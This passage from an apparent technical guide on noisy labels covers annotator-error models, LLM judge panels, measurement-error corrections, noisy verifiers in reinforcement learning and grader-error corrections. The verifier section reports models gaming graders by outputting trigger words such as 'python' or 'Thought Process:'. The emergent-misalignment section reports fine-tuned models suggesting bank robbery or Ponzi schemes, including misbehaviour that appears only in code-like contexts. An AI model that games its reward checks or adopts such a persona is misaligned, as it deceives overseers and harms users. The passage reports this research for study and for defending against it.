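Whitehill and colleagues also ran a simulation with 50 labellers in which half the items were hard. The error rate was 4.5% for GLAD, 8.4% for Dawid-Skene and 11.2% for a majority vote. They report 25 good labellers for every bad one, but the ratio must have been reversed, because a majority vote would almost never fail with 48 good labellers who were right 95% of the time on hard items. The simulation is therefore evidence for GLAD when nearly all labellers are poor.

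GLAD needs fewer labels than Dawid-Skene because it estimates one number per annotator instead of a matrix. That number cannot represent someone who often misses toxic comments but rarely flags harmless ones. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends either method for labels from several language models when their kappa is below 0.4, when one model seems to have a consistent bias, or when items vary in difficulty. Shared mistakes also raise kappa, so a high value does not show that the models' labels are correct.

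### Panels of language models

Many developers now have several language models label the same items and take a vote. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much independent information such a panel provides. Nine models from seven developers performed natural language inference on 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Their labels were compared with the majority answer of 100 people.

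The calculation uses a formula from survey sampling. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

*n*eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. However many similar judges a developer adds, the figure cannot exceed 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

The majority vote of the nine-model panel was right on 72.0% of items. Simulated judges with the same individual error rates but independent errors reached about 94%. Item difficulty explained little of the gap. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent. Dawid-Skene did slightly worse than the majority vote, at 70.7%, as one would expect when its main assumption, independent errors, fails.

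Some of these errors may be defensible readings, since Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs on which people disagree. But on pairs where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, the nine models were worth only 2.7 judges. Kohli estimates that human panels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 judges. That comparison is weaker because Kohli drew ten labels at random from each item's pool, so the estimate cannot reflect any habits that particular people share.

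Using models from different developers helps less than one might hope. The most highly correlated pair in Kohli's panel was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same problem with newer models that chose the better of two answers. The table shows some of their results on two sets of answer pairs, RewardBench and PKU-SafeRLHF. The open-weight models in the table are small ones that anyone can download, and the six leading models include the three in the second row.

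| Panel | Worth in independent judges, RewardBench | Majority vote correct, RewardBench | Worth in independent judges, PKU-SafeRLHF | Majority vote correct, PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models | 2.8 | 70.5% | 2.3 | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 1.4 | 93.3% | 1.4 | 68.0% |
| Six leading models | 1.9 | 90.0% | 2.0 | 67.3% |
| Six leading models and five open-weight models | 3.8 | 91.5% | 3.1 | 71.3% |

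The leading models made fewer mistakes on RewardBench, but their mistakes overlapped more. Adding the five weaker models to the six leading ones brought in more independent information and raised the accuracy of the majority vote on both datasets. But on RewardBench, the panel of three leading models was the most accurate, even though it had the lowest effective number of independent judges. This number is therefore useful for deciding how far to trust a panel's agreement, but it is a poor guide to which panel is most accurate.

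A panel does not always beat its best member. In Kohli's tests, the best single model beat the panel on two of three language inference datasets and tied on the third. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels product attributes for online shops, 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to only 2.6 independent judges, but their vote beat each of them. A developer needs some trusted labels to find out whether the panel or its best member does better on their data.

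Shared mistakes also distort comparisons, because a test that treats ten models' votes on one item as ten separate observations overstates the evidence. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, the difference between two sets of answers was significant under such a test but not under one that treated each item as a single observation.

Newer methods try to model the shared mistakes directly. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, add a term for each pair of judges. With *Jⱼ* equal to 1 if judge *j* says yes and 0 otherwise,

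log [*P*(yes) / *P*(no)] = *b*₀ + Σ *aⱼJⱼ* + Σ *bⱼₖJⱼJₖ*.

If two judges tend to answer yes together when the true label is no, their *bⱼₖ* is negative, and a yes from both counts for less than their two votes would separately. With six models as judges, this method was right on 90% of items in a test of whether a passage answers a question, 79% in a test of toxicity and 68% in a test of whether a summary is accurate. A weighted vote that assumed the judges were independent scored 82%, 72% and 61%.

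These gains are much larger than any that Kohli found from better voting rules. One rule in Kohli's tests, which also used the correlations between judges, closed about a fifth of the gap to independent voting on one dataset and did worse than a majority vote on another. Nobody seems to have run the two approaches on the same data, so it would be sensible to check a method that accounts for dependence between judges on a few hundred trusted labels before relying on it.

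### Separating mistakes from differences of opinion

Every method so far assumes one true label per item. The framework of Chew and colleagues drops that assumption. As well as item difficulty, an annotator's stable tendency and momentary lapses, it includes the fit between a particular annotator and a particular item:

μ*ᵢⱼ* = μ*ⱼ* + δ*ᵢⱼ*.

Here μ*ⱼ* is the shared reading of item *j*, and δ*ᵢⱼ* is the stable difference in how annotator *i* reads it. For example, one person may consistently find "You're being ridiculous" offensive while another does not. A label is then a mistake only if it differs from the annotator's own considered view.

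Chew and colleagues tested the framework on VariErr, a dataset of 500 sentence pairs for language inference. Four annotators labelled the pairs and explained their labels. Two months later, the same four people judged whether each label and explanation made sense, without knowing whose it was.

The main source of error depended on how the study defined the true label. When errors were measured against a consensus label, they varied more between items (a variance of 0.55) than between annotators (0.09), and the odds of an error were nine times as high on ambiguous items. When an error meant that annotators later rejected their own explanation, nearly all the variation was between annotators (1.41). Part of this shift follows from the definition, because annotators who judge only their own work cannot disagree with anyone else. The study also measured momentary lapses poorly, because its two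 "trials" are two ways of scoring one label and nobody labelled an item twice.

Chew and colleagues also propose a diagnostic for whether a task has one shared truth. It models the chance that judge *k* accepts labeller *i*'s answer to item *j*:

logit *P*(accept) = constant + labeller*ᵢ* + judge*ₖ* + item*ⱼ* + pair*ᵢₖ*.

If the item variance is much larger than the rest, some items are hard for everybody and a single truth is plausible. If the labeller and pair variances are much larger than the item variance, people probably hold different but consistent views. The results for VariErr were:

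| Source of variation | Variance | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 1.16 | Some people accept more answers than others |
| Item | 0.94 | Answers to some items are harder to accept |
| Labeller–judge pair | 0.23 | Some people accept each other's answers more often |
| Labeller | 0.02 | Some people's answers win acceptance more often |

Chew and colleagues conclude that VariErr is closer to individual truths. The figures do not fit their criterion, since the labeller and pair variances together are only about a quarter of the item variance. Judges differed most in how strict they were, and a strict judge may read the sentences the same way as a lenient one. It seems safer to attribute the disagreement to a mixture of hard items and personal standards, but four annotators are too few to settle the question. Chew and colleagues also warn that two people may agree because they share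 a shortcut or the same training.

### The case for keeping disagreement

Some researchers argue that it is a mistake to look for a true label on subjective tasks. Chew and colleagues cite several, including Barbara Plank, who calls annotator disagreement "human label variation", and Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty. On this view, if 60% of people find a comment offensive and 40% do not, the dataset should record that split. A majority vote labels the comment offensive and discards the other 40% of judgments. If the same minority loses every vote, its view never appears in the labels used to train a model. Dawid-Skene can make this worse because it gives less weight to anyone who often disagrees with the rest, whether they are careless or have a different point of view.

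The argument has limits because some disagreement is error, even on subjective tasks, and preserving every label preserves those errors too. In VariErr, a typical annotator had about a 7% chance of later rejecting their own explanation. A split among annotators also represents a split in the population only if the annotators resemble that population, so Eckman and colleagues ask for a diverse set of labellers.

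Asking annotators to label the same items again can help distinguish real disagreement from error. An annotator who gives the same answer weeks later probably holds that view, while one who changes it was probably unsure or careless. Dataset builders rarely do this, according to *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), which argues that on subjective tasks an annotator's consistency over time may identify good labels better than agreement between annotators does. Annotators may also repeat a label because they misunderstood the instructions, so it is useful to ask for their reasons too.

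### Choosing what to do with the labels

A dataset builder can combine the labels into one, model each annotator separately, or keep the distribution of labels for each item.

| Approach | Signs that favour it | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Combine into one label | An expert or a document could settle disputes; clearer instructions reduce disagreement; items account for most of the variation | At least three annotators with fairly independent errors, or some trusted labels |
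| Model each annotator | The same people differ in the same way across many items; groups of annotators share a reading | Many labels per person, and a decision about whose view the model should follow |
| Keep the distribution | People repeat their answers but still differ; the share who hold each view matters | Many labels per item, from people who represent the intended population |

The approach also determines how to evaluate a model. Accuracy against a single label suits a task where each item has one correct answer. If the labels are a distribution, a tester should compare the model's probabilities with the share of annotators who gave each answer.

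Keeping the distribution of labels is expensive because it takes many annotators per item. If 60% of people would call a comment offensive, three annotators chosen at random will produce a majority for "not offensive" 35% of the time, and the share who vote "offensive" has a standard error of 28 percentage points. With 100 annotators, the standard error falls to 5 points. Kohli found only a weak correlation (0.30) between how much the nine models disagreed about an item and how much people did, so a panel of models is not a good way to get the distribution more cheaply.

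One project can use more than one approach. A medical dataset might combine doctors' labels into a single answer on whether a scan shows a fracture, but keep the full distribution of their labels for how urgent the case seems. A builder who is unsure which approach to use should store every label with an anonymous identifier for the annotator, because nobody can recover the individual labels from a majority vote.

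## Training models on data with wrong values

Even after an audit, a training set will contain some wrong values. Their effect on a model depends on whether they are in the inputs or the labels, and on whether they follow a pattern that the model can learn.

### Attenuation

Suppose an outcome *Y* rises by exactly 2 for each unit of an input *X*, and *X* has a variance of 1. The instrument that records *X* adds a random error *U* with a variance of 0.25, so the dataset contains *W* = *X* + *U*. A regression line through the recorded values has the slope

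Cov(*W*, *Y*) / Var(*W*) = (2 × 1) / (1 + 0.25) = 1.6.

The error doesn't change the covariance between the recorded input *W* and the outcome *Y*, because it is unrelated to *Y*, but it increases the variance of *W*. The slope is the covariance divided by this variance, so the fitted line is flatter, an effect statisticians call attenuation. The attenuation factor, which multiplies the slope, is 1/1.25 = 0.8, the share of the variance in *W* that comes from real differences. The same random error in *Y* would have scattered the points without changing the slope.

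The attenuation result holds for a single input with "classical" error, meaning error that is random and unrelated to the true value. Bennett, Landry and colleagues (2017) warn in *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error* that with several inputs the bias can go in any direction. Suppose a second input has no effect on *Y* but has a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with *X*, and the dataset records it perfectly. A regression on both gives a slope of 1.5 for the first input and 0.25 for the second. The second slope isn't zero because the regression attributes part of the effect of *X* to the second input, which is correlated with the part of *X* that the faulty measurements don't capture.

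Random error can also hide the shape of a relationship. If air pollution harms people only above a certain level, errors in the readings blur that threshold, and the fitted curve tends to look straighter than the true one.

### Regression calibration and SIMEX

Two standard corrections need only an estimate of the error variance, which researchers can get by measuring some people more than once. Nab and Groenwold (2021), in *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation*, compare them. Regression calibration reverses the attenuation directly:

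1. Fit the model to the recorded values, which gives a slope of 1.6 in the example.
2. Estimate the error variance from the repeat measurements (0.25).
3. Multiply the slope by Var(*W*) / (Var(*W*) − error variance), which is 1.25/1.00. The result is 2.

*Methods for Adjusting for Covariate Measurement Error in Flexible Modeling* (Thiébaut, Perperoglou and colleagues, 2026) describes another version, which replaces each recorded value with the expected true value before fitting the model. In the example, a reading 3 units above the average would become 2.4 units above it.

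Simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX) makes the data worse on purpose, to see how the slope responds:

1. Add extra random error to the recorded inputs, with 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 times the original error variance.
2. Refit the model about 100 times at each level and average the slopes. In the example they are 1.45, 1.33, 1.23 and 1.14.
3. Fit a curve through these slopes and the original 1.6.
4. Extend the curve back to the point where the total error would be zero.

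A quadratic curve gives 1.94 here and a straight line gives 1.81. Both fall short of 2 because the slope changes faster as the error approaches zero, where there are no data.

Nab and Groenwold found the same tendency in practice. Among women at an Australian maternity clinic, an increase of 10 mmHg in a single blood pressure reading was associated with an increase of 1.18 μmol/L in creatinine, a marker of kidney function. Four readings per woman showed that only about 60% of the variance was real rather than measurement error. Regression calibration raised the estimate to 2.04, and SIMEX raised it to 1.67. In simulations, the median bias was 0.8% for regression calibration and −19.0% for SIMEX, so Nab and Groenwold recommend regression calibration. However, it made the estimate less certain, widening the 95% confidence interval from 0.14–2.23 to 0.22–4.23.

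Repeat measurements cannot reveal a systematic error, such as a habit of understating how much one eats. Bennett and colleagues recommend detecting such errors with a calibration study, in which some participants also undergo a more accurate measurement, such as a urine test for protein intake. Standard regression calibration fails when the error depends on the outcome, as when people who have fallen ill recall their diets differently. Multiple imputation, which treats the true values as missing and fills them in several times, can handle errors of this kind.

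### When correction makes predictions worse

The corrected slope of 2 measures how much *Y* changes when *X* changes. The smaller slope of 1.6 is better for predicting *Y* from a new reading *W*, because a very high reading is probably high partly by chance. In the example, predicting *Y* as 1.6*W* gives a mean squared error of 0.8, compared with 1.0 for 2*W*.

If a model will receive inputs with the same kind of error as its training data, the developer should therefore usually train it on the recorded values, uncorrected. For example, a model that will read scanned invoices should learn from the scanner's output, including its misreadings, rather than from clean transcripts. The labels should still be correct.

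When the measurement error changes, the uncorrected model's slope of 1.6 is no longer the best one for prediction. The best slope is 2 with a perfect new instrument and 2/(1 + 1) = 1 with a cheaper one whose error variance is 1. Keeping 1.6 with the cheaper instrument would raise the mean squared error from 2.0 to 2.7. A developer who knows the true slope and the new error variance can calculate the best slope without collecting new outcomes.

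### The noise transition matrix

For categories, the counterpart of an error variance is a noise transition matrix *T*. Its entry *Tₖₗ* is the probability that the dataset records category *l* when the true category is *k*. It has the same form as an annotator's error matrix in the Dawid-Skene model, but it describes the final labels. With two categories, it contains the sensitivity and specificity of the labelling process:

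| | Recorded positive | Recorded negative |
|---|---|---|
| **Truly positive** | sensitivity | 1 − sensitivity |
| **Truly negative** | 1 − specificity | specificity |

If a case has a true probability *p* of being positive, the probability that its label says "positive" is

*q* = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*).

When annotators mislabel 20% of positives as negative and 20% of negatives as positive, a true probability of 0.90 appears in the data as 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.74. Gruber and colleagues showed that an ordinary model learns this distorted probability.

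Forward loss correction builds the matrix into training:

1. The model outputs a probability for each true category.
2. The training program multiplies these by *T* to get the probability of each recorded label.
3. It computes the loss (the penalty for a bad prediction) from those probabilities and the recorded labels, and updates the model.
4. After training, the developer discards step 2 and uses the model's own probabilities.

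An output of 0.90 now becomes 0.74 before the comparison. This matches the proportion of positive labels, so training no longer pushes the output away from the true probability. The correction also reduces the pressure to memorise mistakes. Suppose the model gives a case a 1% chance of being positive, but the case is labelled positive. The usual loss is −ln 0.01, or 4.6. With the correction, the probability of that label is 0.206 and the loss is 1.6.

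Backward correction uses the inverse of *T* to reweight the losses instead. When 20% of labels are flipped, the loss for the recorded label gets a weight of 1.33 and the loss for the other label gets −0.33. These weights give the right loss on average, but they grow quickly as the flip rate rises. At 45%, they are 5.5 and −4.5, and training becomes unstable.

Both corrections need error rates, which a developer can estimate from a validation sample. They also need a fixed list of categories. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) points out that a matrix works poorly for open-ended answers, because a wrong answer to a mathematics problem can be any number.

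### When wrong labels move the decision threshold

A two-class model usually predicts "positive" when its probability exceeds 0.5. If 20% of the labels in each class are flipped, an example with true probability *p* of being positive has probability *q* = 0.2 + 0.6*p* of being labeled positive. Since *q* exceeds 0.5 exactly when *p* does, a model trained on enough of this data makes the same decisions as one trained on perfect labels. Near the threshold, though, the labels carry only 0.6 of the original signal, so the model needs about 1/0.6², or 2.8, times as many examples. Its probabilities are also wrong, because it estimates *q* instead of *p*. *q* cannot exceed 0.8, so a hospital alarm set for risks above 85% would never sound.

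Unequal error rates shift the effective threshold. Suppose annotators miss 30% of toxic comments and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones. A comment with true probability *p* of being toxic is then labeled toxic with probability *q* = 0.05 + 0.65*p*. Since *q* exceeds 0.5 only when *p* exceeds 0.69, a model that learns *q* lets through every comment with a true probability between 0.50 and 0.69. A developer who knows the two error rates can correct this without retraining by lowering the model's threshold to 0.375.

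No single threshold works when the error rate depends on the input. If annotators miss 60% of toxic comments in an unfamiliar dialect and never flag harmless ones, a comment in that dialect with a 0.90 probability of being toxic has only a 0.36 probability of being labeled toxic. A threshold low enough to catch it would be far too low for other comments. The developer needs a separate matrix for each dialect or, better, new labels from people who understand the dialect.

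### Repairing preference data

Chatbot developers often train on preferences, in which a person has picked the better of two replies. A wrong preference teaches the model to favour the worse reply. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, tested how much it helps to repair such errors in HH-RLHF, a public set of about 160,000 preferences from Anthropic.

The researchers flagged about 5% of the pairs because the recorded choices conflicted with those for similar prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared each flagged pair with the similar pair that contradicted it most, and found 3,873 faulty preferences. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on four versions of the data. The last three columns show how often the trained model favoured the reply that the test labels preferred.

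| Training data | Original test labels | Corrected test labels | The 142 test labels that the audit reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncleaned | 68.45% | 69.18% | 69.01% |
| Confirmed errors deleted | 68.76% | 69.57% | 71.83% |
| 2,890 preferences reversed, 974 pairs deleted | **68.96%** | **69.77%** | 70.42% |
| Nearly all flagged pairs deleted, without a model's review | 68.79% | 69.71% | **72.54%** |

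The gains are small. The largest improvement on the reversed labels, 3.5 percentage points, amounts to five of 142 pairs, and each version had only one full training run. In a follow-up that repeated only the last fifth of training with five random seeds, every run on repaired data scored higher on the reversed labels than every run on uncleaned data, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

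The audit probably left most of the errors in place, which is one reason the gains were small. Gemini marked 14.9% of randomly chosen pairs as faulty. At that rate, the dataset would contain about 24,000 faulty preferences, six times as many as the audit found. Gemini's labels are uncertain, though, because models from three companies agreed on only 48% of the test pairs.

The correct labels also offset many of the wrong ones. Late in training on the uncleaned data, the model favoured the recorded choice in 71% of clean pairs but only 41% of confirmed errors, so it favoured the correct choice in most of the mislabelled pairs. Scattered errors like these do limited damage, but correct labels would not offset errors that all pointed the same way.

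### Verifiers that make mistakes

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to each question and a verifier marks each one right or wrong. The verifier may compare the answer with a key, run it against tests if it is a program, or use another model to judge it. Training then raises the probability of the answers marked right relative to the other answers to the same question.

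*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in marking answers right or wrong. Programs that compare answers with a key mostly err by rejecting right answers, such as "0.5" when the key has "1/2". On one set of mathematics problems, such a program rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used to check answers rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

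*Rate or Fate?* (2026) presents a theory in which a single number decides what training does:

*J* = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate = sensitivity + specificity − 1.

A right answer earns *J* more reward on average than a wrong one. If *J* is positive, training still moves towards right answers, but more slowly. If *J* is zero, the model learns nothing, and if it is negative, training moves towards wrong answers. *J* is about 0.90 and 0.50 for the two verifiers above. In the earlier example with 20% flips, *J* is 0.6, the same factor that shrank the signal.

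Experiments with random marking errors roughly agree. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), raising both error rates from 5% to 30% lowered the best average score on programming tests from 0.892 to 0.869, and raising them to 50% lowered it to 0.781. Nearly every figure comes from a single run, and using the best score from each run hides any later decline.

Wrong answer keys are more harmful than random marking errors because they are wrong in the same way every time. Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a question, of which six are right, five contain the same common mistake and five contain other mistakes. If the key is a random wrong number, no answer matches it, so every answer gets zero and the model learns nothing from the question. If the key contains the common mistake, the verifier rejects all six right answers and accepts five of the ten wrong ones. *J* for this question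 is then 1 − 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and training reinforces the mistake. The average *J* for a dataset can be well above zero even when the dataset contains many such questions.

The worst errors are those that a model can learn to trigger. In an arithmetic experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python". The trained model's accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a correct verifier. In another study, a model grader tended to approve answers that opened like careful reasoning, and after training, 94% of the trained model's outputs were only the words "Thought Process:". Such a verifier can look accurate before training, when few answers contain the trigger, so developers should measure its errors on the model's latest answers throughout training.

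### Why experiments disagree about tolerable noise

Published estimates of how many wrong answers training can tolerate range from almost none to more than half.

| Wrong values | Task and model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes to the correct number | Mathematics | Good results with 60% wrong; with 90% wrong, worse than training on one correct example |
| The model's most frequent wrong answer | Mathematics and science, Qwen models | Gains survive up to 70% wrong |
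| The model's most frequent wrong answer | Mathematics and science with Llama; graph problems with Qwen | Results deteriorate from 50% wrong |
| The model's own wrong answers, rechecked | Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1.5 points below clean data with 10% wrong, 9.8 points with 100% |
| Human errors in 62% of examples | Database queries, five models | 5.7 to 12.1 points below corrected data |

The first row comes from *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), the next two from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), and the last two from *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026).

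The type of error explains much of the disagreement. Random wrong numbers mostly make questions useless for training, whereas using the model's own mistakes as answers can reward it for being wrong instead of right. Some of the earlier evidence that models tolerate wrong answers was also faulty. One well-known experiment reported good results from training on answers that were all supposed to be wrong, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of them were right. Once they removed these, training on the rest did no better than rewarding the model only for putting its answer in the required format.

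The studies also use different baselines. A model can keep most of its gains over the untrained model, as in the second row, and still be several points worse than one trained on clean data, as in the fourth. A developer deciding whether to pay for better labels needs the comparison with clean data.

Results also depend on the model. Gupta and Joshi report that one Qwen model improved by 21.4 points on a mathematics benchmark after training on random rewards and by 29.1 points after training on correct ones, while Llama models improved little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause. Qwen may have already seen the benchmark, since it could complete 54.6% of the problems when given the first 60% of each, while Llama could complete 3.8%. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used Qwen, so much of the evidence that models tolerate wrong values may not apply to other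 models. All five models in the last row lost accuracy despite their size, which ranged from 32 billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

Noise correction works only for the type of noise it assumes. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a checker rejected correct answers written in certain formats, and forward correction raised the final score from 20.4 to 31.2. Zhu and Kang tried a similar method on data with wrong answer keys and supplied the true error rate, but results did not consistently improve. A single error rate for the whole dataset does not identify which questions have wrong keys.

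Correcting the labels worked better. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of a small model on the same medical calculations, one with the original MedCalc-Bench labels and one with labels they had recomputed. On 50 disputed cases whose answers physicians had worked out, the copy trained on the original labels averaged 38.4% and the copy trained on the recomputed labels averaged 51.9%, a difference of about seven cases. On 887 test cases the gap was 8.7 points, but the answer key there was the recomputed labels, which favoured the copy trained on labels from the same source.

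### Broad misbehaviour from narrow errors

Training a model on wrong answers can also change how it behaves on unrelated subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and it began to give malicious answers to ordinary questions. They called the effect emergent misalignment.

Training a model on wrong advice in one field can make it misbehave in others. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of incorrect advice in a single field, such as health, law or car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Models trained on correct advice did not behave this way. Subtle errors, which reviewers are less likely to notice, caused slightly more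 misbehaviour than absurd ones. Reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect.

Wang and colleagues traced much of the behaviour to an internal feature that is most active on text by morally dubious characters. They propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining, and that training on bad advice strengthens the kind who would give it, so the model answers other questions as that character too.

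In datasets that all had 6,000 examples but different shares of wrong ones, misbehaviour appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, but for code the share had to reach 75%. The internal feature became more active with only 5% wrong examples, a level at which the behavioural tests detected no misbehaviour.

Those tests may have missed misbehaviour that appears only in certain contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even with 90% insecure code, the model gave malicious answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. When the researchers asked for the answers as a Python string, which resembled the training data, the rate was 25.0%. It was still 22.3% when insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, and some misbehaviour remained when it made up 5%.

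These two studies used different kinds of correct examples. Wang and colleagues mixed insecure code with secure code, so a model couldn't tell from the format of a request which kind of answer to give. The other study mixed code with conversation, so a model could learn to behave badly only around code. A low rate of bad behavior on standard questions therefore doesn't show that a small share of bad data is harmless. Testers should also use questions that resemble the suspect examples.

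The same caution applies to repairing a model afterwards. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated the misbehaviour on their tests by training the model on about 120 examples of secure code. Dubiński and colleagues trained their models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of good conversation, but the models still misbehaved when a prompt contained cues from the code.

Bad examples also differ in how much they influence a model, which a percentage doesn't show. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. About 45% of its answers to test questions were then harmful. Removing a random 20% of the examples made almost no difference. Removing the 20% they estimated to be most influential lowered the rate to about 40%, while removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%.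 Training on only a random 5% of the examples, about 295, caused as much misbehaviour as training on the full set. The amount of good data alongside the bad may therefore matter more than the number of bad examples.

Studies disagree on how widely the effect occurs. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent misbehaviour in only two of 12 open models, with larger models affected more. Stopping training early usually prevented the misbehaviour while keeping over 90% of task performance. Paulo and colleagues found misbehaviour in every model they tried, including some with only about a billion parameters. Their data consisted entirely of bad advice, which was more harmful than insecure code in Wang and colleagues' tests.

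In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on five mixtures of correct and wrong data in four fields to find how much wrong data is safe. They write in one place that 10% to 25% wrong data has an insignificant effect and in another that it sharply reduces both performance and safety, so the paper gives no usable threshold.

### Relabelling, removing, down-weighting or modelling the noise

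As with test items, relabelling is better than removal when a reviewer can find the right answer with reasonable effort. It is also the only one of the four options that replaces systematic mistakes with correct examples for the model to learn from. The medical calculations and database queries are good candidates for relabelling because an expert can work out the answers.

Removing examples makes sense when their correct answers can't be recovered or when they could teach a model harmful behaviour. Diluting bad advice with good advice is a poor substitute, because Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained this way can misbehave even when they do well on tests.

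Modelling the noise makes sense when there are too many errors to review, the categories are fixed, and a validation sample shows that error rates are similar across kinds of input. If the rates differ between a few known groups, each group can have its own matrix of error rates.

Down-weighting suits labels that are doubtful but probably right. For a choice between two options, a label with a probability *e* of being wrong carries an average signal of 1 − 2*e*. This is 1 for a label that is certainly right, 0 for a coin toss and negative for a label that is probably wrong. Gemini faulted 32.4% of the flagged HH-RLHF preferences, so on average they still carried about a third of the signal of a label that is certainly right. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of models that trained on their own majority answers, with a weak verifier as a check. Weighting the votes by the verifier's verdicts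 improved every result, but using the verdicts to discard answers made results worse.

The main danger of removing examples with suspect labels is losing hard examples whose labels are correct. Many filters delete the examples with the highest loss, on the theory that a model learns correct labels first. But loss is also high for unusual cases with correct labels. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 examples, including 500 of a rare disease, and 5% of all labels are wrong. A filter deletes 800 examples, of which 400 have wrong labels and 400 have correct ones. The share of wrong labels falls from 5% to about 1%. But if 250 of the 400 correctly labeled examples were cases of the rare disease, the filter has removed more than half of the correctly labeled examples of that disease.

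The same problem occurred with the preference data, a real dataset. Song and colleagues deleted 8,344 pairs, almost all of those flagged, although Gemini had found no fault in 4,969 of them. The model still improved, perhaps because a set of 160,000 pairs contains many similar ones. A small or specialised dataset may not have similar examples to replace those deleted. Song and colleagues also exempted the most isolated 1.5% of prompts from deletion, because a prompt with no close neighbours can look contradictory merely because it is unusual. The exemption left only 39 confirmed errors in the data.

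A developer can check for this damage by training one model on the filtered data and another on the unfiltered data, then comparing them on a trusted test set, with separate scores for rare groups. Running the same filter on the test set would hide the damage, because it would delete the hard cases on which the filtered model does worse.

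## Correcting evaluation scores for grader errors

Comparing two trained models requires marking their answers, and many answers are too varied to match against a key. Developers therefore often use a model to grade them, but its mistakes distort the scores. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from a test that misses some cases and flags some healthy people. Their correction also works for graders, with right answers taking the place of disease cases. It requires people to mark a sample of the answers, and those marks alone sometimes give a more precise score than the corrected grader does.

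### The Rogan-Gladen estimator

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). For a grader, let θ be the share of answers that are truly right and *p* the share that the grader passes. As with mislabelled training data,

*p* = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

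θ = (*p* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and model A gets 700 of 1,000 answers right. The grader passes 630 of the right answers and 90 of the wrong ones, so the observed pass rate is 72%. The corrected score is (0.72 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 70%, which matches the true accuracy. If model B has a pass rate of 78%, its corrected score is 80%. The raw gap of 6 points understates the true gap of 10 because each point of true accuracy moves the pass rate by only 0.6 points.

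*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the true accuracy at which the two kinds of grader error cancel, (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity). For this grader it is 75%. Raw scores are too high for models below that accuracy, such as model A, and too low for models above it, such as model B.

The grader's pass rate should lie between 30% (every answer wrong) and 90% (every answer right). A pass rate of 25% would give a corrected accuracy of −8%. An impossible result like this can arise by chance, or because the assumed error rates do not apply to these answers.

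*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, by Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, gives a medical example that comes close to this. Of 225 pregnant participants in an East African study, 12 (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. In a separate validation study, the test was positive for 208 of 221 infected people and negative for 31 of 32 uninfected people. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, mostly because specificity was estimated from only 32 people. One more false positive among them would have lowered the estimate to −1.0%.

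For a scale with more than two grades, the correction uses a matrix of error rates, like the noise transition matrix used in training. Lee and colleagues simulated a grader that avoided extreme scores when rating 1,000 papers on a six-point scale. It rated about 312 papers "weak accept" although the true number was 250, and the correction brought the estimate down to about 265. Estimating the matrix requires enough human labels for every grade, which are hard to get when some grades are rare.

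### The standard error of a corrected score

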